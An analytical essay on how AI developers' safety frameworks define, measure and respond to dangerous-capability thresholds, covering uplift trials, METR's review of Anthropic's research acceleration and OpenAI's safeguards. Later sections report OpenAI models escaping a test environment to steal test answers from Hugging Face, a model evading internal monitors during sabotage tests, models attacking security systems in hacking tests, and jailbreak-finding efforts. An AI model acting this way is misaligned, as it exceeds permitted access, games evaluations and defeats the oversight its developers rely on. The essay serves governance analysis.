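OpenAI's cyber tests check for individual skills that experts believe are bottlenecks for attackers. Another approach is to have people attempt a harmless version of a large part of the scenario, some with the model and some without it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* calls this a threat simulation. Evaluators who use it don't have to guess correctly which skill is the bottleneck. Two such trials from 2025 had very different results.

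Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The group with only the internet scored 25 percent on average. The group with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as high.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied practical laboratory work instead. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the main sequence, compared with 6.6 percent in the group that had only the internet. Chance could easily explain that difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success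 rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent credible interval (the range that probably contains the true figure) from 0.74 to 2.62.

If the threshold were a doubling of success, the laboratory trial couldn't show whether it had been crossed. The estimated ratio of success rates is below 2, but its interval extends well above 2. Only about four people in one group and five in the other finished the whole sequence. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had. By the time the results appeared in 2026, companies had released stronger models than those tested.

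Anthropic's trial found a larger effect, but the groups were very small and the participants only had to write a plan. Carrying out a plan also takes a laboratory, materials and practical skill. The difference between the two results may come partly from the participants or the models. Still, an evaluator who tested only planning would probably be more worried than one who tested only laboratory work. If a framework specifies an uplift of 2 but not the task, the choice of task could determine whether the evaluator concludes that the threshold has been crossed.

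A large, well-designed trial could show whether a model has crossed a narrow threshold, such as doubling novices' success at a particular exercise. It would provide weaker evidence about whether those novices could carry out a real attack. A null result would apply only to the models in the trial.

To assess how much a model could help with new weapons, Anthropic relies heavily on expert opinion. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 couldn't functionally replace the rare specialists in its threshold. In *Review of the CB risk determination*, outside reviewers agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that human participants in one automated biology test had received 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model. If more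 computing would have improved the model's score, the test understated its ability. The reviewers wanted a third party to check the result, as Anthropic had arranged for some other risks.

### When a company cannot rule it out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections called ASL-3, including filters against dangerous requests and tighter security for the model. It had concluded that it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold requiring these protections. It had not determined that the model had crossed it.

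The decision followed from where Anthropic had placed the burden of proof. Anthropic says that since October 2024 its policy had required it to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Under this rule, doubt leads to more protection. If the policy had required proof that the model was dangerous, the same evidence could have led to a release with weaker safeguards.

OpenAI likewise gave ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks for users, a High rating for biology as a precaution, as NTI's *Risky Business* describes. It did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity and applied the safeguards for that level. OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence that this model reaches our High threshold", but the model had passed all three tests, so OpenAI couldn't rule this out.

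Triggering safeguards on doubt alone is a sensible way to deal with poor measurement, because a trial can take months and attackers could use the model in the meantime. It also gives the company less reason to argue over the meaning of "meaningful", and the company can revise its decision later. Companies do sometimes conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, though the conclusion depends on their own judgement. By September 2026, Anthropic had moved beyond precaution and judged that Mythos 5.1 could help people with basic technical training make known weapons. OpenAI similarly began restricting Astra on preliminary evidence before it confirmed the Critical rating.

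But "cannot rule out" needs a definition too. No one can completely rule out that a capable model would help some attacker, so a company that took the phrase literally would apply its strongest safeguards to almost every model. In practice, the company has to decide how much doubt is enough to require those safeguards. OpenAI's three cyber tests partly solve this problem because if a model fails one, OpenAI has a specific reason to keep it below High. Without such tests, a company could leave its standard for doubt as vague as the threshold itself.

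The default may also weaken as the consequences become more burdensome. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections when it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would help with known weapons. For Mythos 5 and new weapons, Anthropic called its decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" but still found the model below the threshold. Anthropic may have had better evidence against the second danger, and gentic.news, an AI news site, reports that it introduced protective measures for both. Even so, an outsider would have had trouble predicting from the words "significantly help" and "functionally substitute" that uncertainty would lead to a precautionary rating in one case and a finding of "not crossed" in the other.

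The news site argues that poor measurement biases companies towards deciding that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, and it recommends intermediate warning levels. For example, a company might add some protections when experts first disagree about a model, and more when a trial finds a clear effect. This would make each decision less dramatic and give the company a reason to act before it had conclusive evidence. The company would also have to define more levels, each with its own task, baseline and pass mark.

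## Can a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research be measured?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both put numbers in their thresholds for AI research, which makes these thresholds look more exact than biological and cyber ones. But in autumn 2026, after outside evaluators had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, it was still unclear whether the company's observed progress had passed its threshold. These thresholds mostly concern how quickly a whole company improves its models. Evaluators can't observe the same company working without AI, so they have to compare it with its own past.

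### A fivefold speed-up at OpenAI

OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it meets either a leading indicator, meant as an early sign, or a lagging one. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

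The fraction is exact, but an evaluator would need several other definitions to use it. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation but doesn't explain how to recognise another step of the same size. Counting releases won't work, since a company can release a new version whenever it likes. OpenAI also gives no metric for deciding whether one model's lead over another in 2026 is equivalent to a lead in 2024, and "several months" could mean three or nine. It provides no test for the leading indicator either. If a model chose experiments better than any scientist but was poor at deciding which questions to study, two evaluators could easily disagree about whether it was superhuman.

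The lagging indicator may also come too late. If "several months" means six, then at five times the 2024 pace OpenAI would make two and a half years of progress before the indicator applied. A June 2026 critique of the threshold put the figure at about three years, which is slightly too high on these assumptions. But the assumptions are generous to OpenAI, because they treat the pace as jumping fivefold overnight. If it rose steadily over the preceding year, OpenAI would make another three years of progress during that year, for a total of five and a half years of progress in 18 months.

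The critique also argued that measurement error could hide even a fivefold speed-up. One of the better-measured trends in AI is how long it takes to double the efficiency of pre-training algorithms, the methods used in the first and largest stage of training. The 95 percent interval for that time still runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. If an evaluator knew both the 2024 pace and the current pace only that well, with independent errors, a measured speed-up of 5 could mean a true speed-up of anywhere from about 2.2 to 11. That would be good evidence that progress had accelerated, so the critique seems too pessimistic on that point, but it wouldn't show that the speed-up had reached 5. A measured speed-up of 2 could mean a true value of anywhere from about 0.9 to 4.5, so progress might not have accelerated. A high threshold is therefore easier to measure, but much of the danger may already be present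 by the time a company reaches it.

### A limit on task length

The critique proposed instead that a developer halt when a model passed two months on METR's 50 percent time horizon, with an independent body deciding whether that had happened. A model with a two-month horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people two months. That is roughly how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference will accept.

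Unlike OpenAI's wording, this would let an evaluator test a single model without reconstructing how fast OpenAI was moving in 2024 or waiting for several months of rapid progress. But "two months" needs a definition, because a month contains about 170 working hours and 730 hours in total. If time horizons double every three and a half months, as the critique assumed, choosing one measure over the other would move the date of the halt by about seven months.

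Evaluators would also need suitable tasks. If they used 20 tasks and paid three people to do each one, a single set of human results would take ten person-years of work. METR's researchers already have trouble with shorter tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

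A more basic objection is that the test may not be valid, meaning that it may not measure the ability that matters. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the same gap applied at the limit of two working months, a model that reached the limit could handle only about ten hours of real work at OpenAI. The halt might then come well before AI could do research on its own. Some people would welcome that margin, but the company would have to justify it.

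The case for an independent judge is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the choice of metric. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement, even though a Critical rating there could be very costly for the company.

### Anthropic's doubling

Anthropic has set a lower line and defined it more fully. Under its July 2026 policy, a company-wide threshold for automated research applies if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It also applies if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For that, Anthropic's conditions are:

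- It must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in AI's aggregate capabilities.
- The comparison is with both the rate it would expect and the fastest extended rate it has observed, in each case without significant AI contributions to research. "Extended" means over at least three model generations.
- Much of the speed-up must plausibly come from AI doing research or engineering work, as opposed to extra staff, computing or general productivity.
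- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

Anthropic counts progress as doubled if one year brings as much as two years would at the baseline rate. In its example, the amount of computing and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a baseline year, which multiplies a model's "effective" scale by 9. A company moving at double the rate would multiply it by 81 in one year, as much as in two baseline years.

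Anthropic warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, and the difference is large. If computing still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year to bring the total to 81. That is three triplings instead of the usual one, so algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast as usual. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a range of two to three times. In a simple model where researchers' labour and the computing they need for experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

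In the same model, if AI doubled researchers' productivity, algorithmic progress would be about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. A reader who mistook Anthropic's "double" for a doubling of productivity would therefore declare the threshold crossed far too early. Google DeepMind has deleted a "2x" figure from its own threshold, but Anthropic has kept its number and tried to explain it.

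### Asking the staff

Anthropic used to rely heavily on its employees' opinions to judge whether a model had crossed its AI-research threshold. In March 2025, it split that threshold into two, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. By the time Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, models had reached the top of most of its tests for autonomous work, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model couldn't automate research.

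METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious problems with this survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its supporting software. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who thought the chance was 40 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero, so even a unanimous result couldn't show that the risk was very low.

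Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but noted that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result. Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic was using it to decide whether the model had reached the next safety level. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

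METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "below 1 percent". It also wanted Anthropic to consider that AI could greatly accelerate research before replacing anyone. If AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously without AI crossing a threshold for full automation.

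Employees' estimates of their own speed-up are no easier to interpret. An online commenter, wunan, pointed to an Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median speed-up of 2 and a mean above 3. A few very high answers must have pulled up the mean, and a company's result would depend on which average it used. Because of its earlier experiments, METR also doubts that people can judge how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) ran a larger survey that asked about the value of AI tools in three ways.

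Controlled trials would normally be the remedy, but they are getting harder to run as AI improves. METR (2026) found in February that its trial of software developers was missing many of the tasks that the developers expected AI to help with most, so the trial probably understated AI's benefit.

Output figures, by contrast, can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that code written per engineer per day had grown eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to infer the true gain from Anthropic's code figures, but some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

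### What METR found at Anthropic

By August 2026, Anthropic was tracking the rate of progress directly. It concluded in its public risk report for that month that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE noted that the company was less confident of this than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

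METR had access to the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and two is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the estimates, so the public wording, "less than two", made the result sound much clearer than it was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed".

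METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day, 5 November. METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

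The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into a single score. METR found that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists METR's alternative calculations. Several of them appear here beside other estimates from the same months.

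| Measurement | Speed-up | At least double? |
|---|---|---|
| AECI before adding the newest internal models | About 1.7 | No |
| AECI with those models | 1.9 | Just below, but the interval includes 2 |
| AECI under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | Depends on the choice |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | No |
| Leading indicator in the private August report | 1.97 | Just below |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | Too close to call |
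| Employees' estimates of their own speed-up | About 12 | Measures something else |

The last figure comes from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji. It is close to the tenfold increase in labour that Cotra thinks is needed to double progress, so it may be consistent with the other estimates. But it is weak evidence, and METR treated it as such.

### Which baseline, and which models?

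Anthropic's threshold doesn't name an index or give dates for the baseline, and either choice could determine whether the threshold is met. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads the recent AECI trend as about 29 points a year. At that rate, a 1.9-fold speed-up implies a baseline of about 15.3 points a year. If the baseline were 14.5, the same recent progress would count as a doubling.

The true baseline could be higher or lower. Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which may make the later acceleration look larger than it is. The policy guards against this by requiring a comparison with the fastest extended period, but three generations could cover very different lengths of time depending on what counts as a generation. An older baseline would raise the ratio. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress on several measures had already accelerated around the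 arrival of reasoning models in 2024, so comparing today with the years before that would combine two separate accelerations.

The result also depends on which models are included. With only public models, an evaluator could reasonably conclude that Anthropic made one large jump with its Mythos model and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay's alternative fit combines the jump with a lasting increase in pace to 1.63 times the earlier rate. Under that fit, a year containing the jump might bring two years' worth of progress, but the continuing trend would be less than double the earlier rate. Anthropic defines "double" in terms of progress in a year, which suggests counting the jump, but its condition about a continuing trend gives an evaluator a reason to leave the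 jump out.

"The rate we'd expect" could mean the fastest rate before AI contributed much or the rate today without AI's contributions, and the choice could change the answer. Cotra used the first meaning when she concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The observed evidence doesn't support that conclusion under the second meaning. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the total pace is 1.9 times the old one, the other 20 percent would have raised it to about 1.2 times without AI, so the current pace is only about 1.6 times what it would be without AI. If AI's share of the acceleration stayed at 80 percent, total progress would have to reach almost 2.7 times the old rate to count as a doubling.

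Another limitation of all the AECI figures is that the benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks with results a grader can check. METR and Epoch AI both caution that progress on other kinds of tasks may be different. Anthropic's models are also approaching the top scores on many of its benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to see. An index like this could overstate progress towards automated research and still miss part of a later acceleration.

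### "Observe or expect"

Anthropic declared the threshold met without deciding whether its observed progress had doubled. In the original prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, it stated that it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In an amendment on 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, it announced that it had done so "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", which it distinguished from what it had observed in current models.

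In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged that the model itself had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a particular model and the other is about where the company's research is going. Without the words "or expect", the same evidence could have led Anthropic to report that it was still below the threshold.

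Including expectations makes sense because benchmark scores show a faster trend only after the research behind them is finished. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. OpenAI's lagging indicator doesn't include expectations. It requires several months at five times the 2024 pace, so even the threefold acceleration that METR considered possible at Anthropic would fall well short.

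But expectations are much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic hasn't specified which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Its policy also sets no time limit, so read literally, it would let a company that expected progress to double in ten years declare the threshold crossed today. A company that wanted to avoid the label could wait until it was almost certain of the acceleration. The policy needs a date and a probability to rule out these readings.

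Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, because it believed the information could help other developers accelerate. METR was free to disclose its overall conclusions and to say where redactions mattered, but readers have to trust its judgement. Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies, although they give it access and free use of their models. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in the future if it criticises redactions.

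METR's role at Anthropic was also weaker than the one the June critique wanted an independent body to have. METR could examine the evidence and publish its opinion, but Anthropic alone decided whether the threshold applied. If Anthropic decides that it does, its policy requires outside review of any risk report on such models that has significant redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, can request an outside review in either case. Without such a request, the policy requires one only after Anthropic has decided that a model has crossed the threshold.

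Anthropic could make the threshold much easier to apply by stating the missing choices in advance. An invented version might read:

> We will consider progress to have doubled if our AECI scores, including those of internal models, rise at least twice as fast over 12 months as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, or if we forecast at least a 50 percent chance of this happening within the next six months. We will show the data and the forecast to an outside evaluator, who will publish a verdict.

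On METR's central estimate of 1.9, the observed part of this test would not yet apply, and the result would depend on the forecast. Anthropic would still have to decide how to treat uncertainty and what to do when the benchmarks become too easy for its models. If it replaced the index, it would need to rescore the old models on the new one, because otherwise a change in the benchmarks could look like a change in the speed of research.

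## How exactly must a framework state what follows when a threshold is crossed?

A framework fully specifies the response to a crossed threshold when it states which safeguards are required, how strong they must be, and how the company will measure their strength. It also sets a deadline, names who decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and states what happens if they aren't ready.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is firm on some of these points and leaves others open. The table covers OpenAI's response to a model rated High for cybersecurity.

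| Question | OpenAI's answer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which safeguards? | Security controls, protections against misuse, and protections against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) | Which particular protections against misuse and misalignment |
| How strong? | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | How much risk may remain |
| Measured how? | OpenAI chooses a test and a pass mark for each safeguard | The tests and the pass marks |
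| By when? | Security during development, misuse protections before outside release, misalignment protections for "large-scale internal deployment" | How much internal use is "large-scale" |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; the board may reverse the decision | When the board has to step in |
| What if they aren't ready? | OpenAI doesn't release the model | What happens to a model that staff already use |

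OpenAI promises that if it later finds evidence that a safeguard isn't working, it will check the evidence and review whether its protections are sufficient. It doesn't promise to withdraw the model or to finish the review by a particular date.

In August 2026, OpenAI described a much more exact response outside the framework. Automated monitors watch its most capable models during training and testing, and page the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Unless those teams can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This specifies who has to act, how quickly, and what they should do if they are still unsure. OpenAI also aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something, so a dangerous run could continue for about an hour. The company estimated that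 the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity it covers, but gave no figure for how many real violations the monitors catch.

### A list, an outcome or a measurable standard

A company can promise particular measures, promise a result, or set a score that a safeguard has to reach. OpenAI has done all three.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists security requirements for High models, including multi-factor authentication, regular access reviews, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and staff on call around the clock. An auditor can easily check each item, but a company could meet them all and still be vulnerable to theft, because the list doesn't specify how capable an attacker the company must be able to stop. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, asks OpenAI to discuss which threats and attackers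 it plans to withstand and which it doesn't.

OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm describes an outcome. OpenAI can therefore use whatever measures work best for a particular model, and a measure that fails in practice doesn't fulfill the promise. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But it doesn't say how unlikely that harm must be, so an outsider can't tell when the risk is small enough.

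In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI set a measurable standard for one safeguard, a filter that must catch at least 90 percent of cybersecurity content. The filter sends the conversations it catches to a second monitor, which looks for dangerous content. OpenAI reported results for this monitor but gave no minimum. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught 77.8 percent of dangerous prompts and 88.8 percent of dangerous responses. If those figures applied to ordinary traffic and the two steps failed independently, together they would catch about 80 percent of dangerous responses. The true figure may well be higher, since ordinary traffic is easier, but requiring the filter to catch 90 percent doesn't guarantee that the whole system will.

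If a framework sets no pass mark for the whole system, bad test results don't have to change the release decision. OpenAI's testers spent 1,375 hours looking for "universal jailbreaks", methods that got dangerous answers to all six of its sample requests. They found six such jailbreaks, or about one every 230 hours. The UK government's AI Security Institute then took about ten hours to develop one that worked on 78 percent of a set of harmful requests, with up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks its testers had found were no reason to delay the release, partly because the model had other layers of protection. That may have been right. But if OpenAI had promised that a skilled team would need at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak, then after the institute's result it would have had to improve the safeguards or admit that it was breaking its promise.

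OpenAI still reports results without saying in advance what would be good enough. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5 percent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but nothing in the framework shows whether 85 percent would also have been enough.

### Why security comes out most exact

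OpenAI writes that it "will require" its list of security practices for High models. For misuse and misalignment, it offers only examples of safeguards that it "could consider".

One reason is that companies have been protecting secrets for decades, so OpenAI can borrow from established standards such as ISO 27001, which outside auditors already know how to check. The work also changes little from one model to the next, because stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, means copying files regardless of what the model can do.

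Misuse is harder because anyone with an account could be an attacker, and a criminal may ask for the same thing as a company testing its own network. On the difficult examples, only 24 percent of the responses flagged by GPT-5.3-Codex's second monitor were dangerous. Making it more sensitive would probably have blocked more legitimate work. Publishing the exact rules could also help attackers get around them. Methods of testing safeguards are still changing. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on the protected model, but now calls this approach flawed. A model could refuse every test question and still help someone who found a jailbreak.

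For loss of control, OpenAI has to show how a model would behave if it had both a reason and an opportunity to deceive people. The company might argue that the model "consistently applies human values in novel settings", but testers can't try every novel setting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to commit sabotage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls its risk tiers for loss of control "exploratory", except where they concern AI self-improvement.

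Some aspects of alignment can already be measured. OpenAI built a test that gave models very hard hacking tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. A framework could set a maximum rate for such behaviour, although a model that passed might still misbehave in a different situation. A company can also specify deadlines, decision-makers and what happens if safeguards aren't ready without knowing how to measure alignment, so the immaturity of the science is a poor excuse for leaving them out.

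### Promises to stop

Companies are careful when they promise to stop developing a model. xAI writes only that it "may" shut a system down. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic dropped its core pause commitment in February 2026. OpenAI sounds firmer. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, the company says it will "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard".

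But this condition could be very easy to meet because, read literally, it only requires OpenAI to specify the safeguards. Elsewhere, the framework does require Critical models to have sufficient safeguards during development, so a written plan alone shouldn't be enough. But it contains no Critical standard to compare those safeguards against. OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model became that capable. The framework also doesn't define "development", which might or might not include small experiments and safety research.

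In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had rated one of the models, Sol, only High, but several people quoted in Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, thought the incident showed Critical abilities and should have triggered a halt. One of them, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, acknowledged that the Critical threshold's wording left room for dispute. It refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the ones used against Hugging Face were severe enough.

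OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident. It then began to suspect that Astra, which hadn't been involved, might be Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in response, but only for work on Astra that didn't yet meet new security controls. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating.

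Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. If the new controls amounted to a Critical standard, work that met them could continue. If "halt" means all development must stop until OpenAI has written and met such a standard, a partial pause wasn't enough. The wording also leaves unclear whether the halt should begin when OpenAI can't rule out a Critical rating or only when it confirms one. The delays were a heavy burden on OpenAI, so the vague wording didn't prevent a serious response. But outsiders can't tell how much less OpenAI could have done without breaking its promise.

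Firm wording can leave a developer as much discretion as "may". Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a model "is not deployed" if its remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" and OpenAI hasn't reduced it sufficiently, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

### When a competitor releases something dangerous

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer judge a model's risk, or relax its safeguards, based on what competitors have released. OpenAI's applies if the company can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI then "could adjust" its requirements, but only if it judges that this won't "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

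A reasonable argument for such a clause is that if criminals can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards, strict limits on OpenAI's model may protect few people and make security workers' jobs harder. But the clause lets the least careful competitor set the minimum. If that competitor stops 5 percent of attacks, OpenAI could reduce its own rate from 95 percent to 6 percent and still have the stronger safeguards. The condition about overall risk should prevent this if it would do real damage, but OpenAI makes that assessment itself and doesn't define "meaningfully".

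The duty to announce the change is more useful because anyone can see whether OpenAI has done it. However, OpenAI's advisory group also considers "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether ordinary safeguards are enough. A competitor's release could therefore influence a decision without OpenAI formally using the clause or announcing anything. OpenAI could prevent this by applying the same conditions whenever a competitor's model leads it to accept weaker safeguards.

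### What OpenAI's framework demands

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, analysed OpenAI's wording using affordance theory, which describes what objects enable people to do. In its terms, a locked door refuses entry, while a "keep out" sign only requests that people stay away. They sorted passages by whether each one demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action. Demands and refusals are the strongest categories because people can't work around them. They examined what the text meant for the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee, and separately compared the framework's coverage with 24 categories of risk in an MIT database.

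Coggins and colleagues found that the framework prioritised evaluations in only three of the 24 categories and required none. It allowed the chief executive to reject the advisory group's recommendations or decide without the group. The board could reverse such a decision, but the chief executive sat on the oversight committee. They concluded that the framework didn't guarantee any measures to reduce risk.

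The finding that the chief executive alone can accept whatever risk remains matters a lot for graders, because someone who read only the table of required safeguards could easily miss it. But the broader conclusion relies on a very strict definition of a demand. One of the researchers' reasons is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no voluntary policy could demand anything, however exact its wording, so the method wouldn't distinguish a good policy from a bad one on this point.

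Their claim that OpenAI "encourages" releasing models with Medium capabilities also seems too strong. Removing the Medium label allows such releases, but OpenAI removed it because the label had played no practical role in the framework.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. Under the framework, this rating requires security controls, protections against misuse and, for large-scale internal deployment, safeguards against misalignment. On 10 February, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that The Midas Project had alleged that OpenAI released the model without the misalignment safeguards.

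OpenAI had been monitoring its own staff's use of such models for five months, but the monitors worked after the fact, so they couldn't stop a harmful action. The company acknowledged that this monitoring wouldn't be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it assesses whether its protections are sufficient.

OpenAI argued that it didn't need one. It wrote in a note in the system card that it had recently realised the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction. OpenAI didn't believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

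The text partly supports OpenAI's reading. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears where the framework describes the risk that a model with both abilities could get around the company's controls. If the misalignment safeguards address only that risk, it makes sense to require them only when both abilities are present. But the list of required safeguards contains no such condition. A separate rule under long-range autonomy also requires a misalignment report if a model is High in any category. On OpenAI's reading, the line about cybersecurity would add little to that rule.

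The literal reading therefore seems more natural. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, says Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

OpenAI's reading would have been easier to accept with a good test for long-range autonomy, but the company admitted that it lacked "robust evaluations" and relied on expert judgement and proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. According to its system card, the model had failed Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

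OpenAI had rated the model High because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, but it declined to apply the autonomy label because it had no evidence that the model qualified. If OpenAI had applied the first standard to long-range autonomy too, its weak tests would probably not have been enough to rule autonomy out, and the safeguards would have been required even on its own reading.

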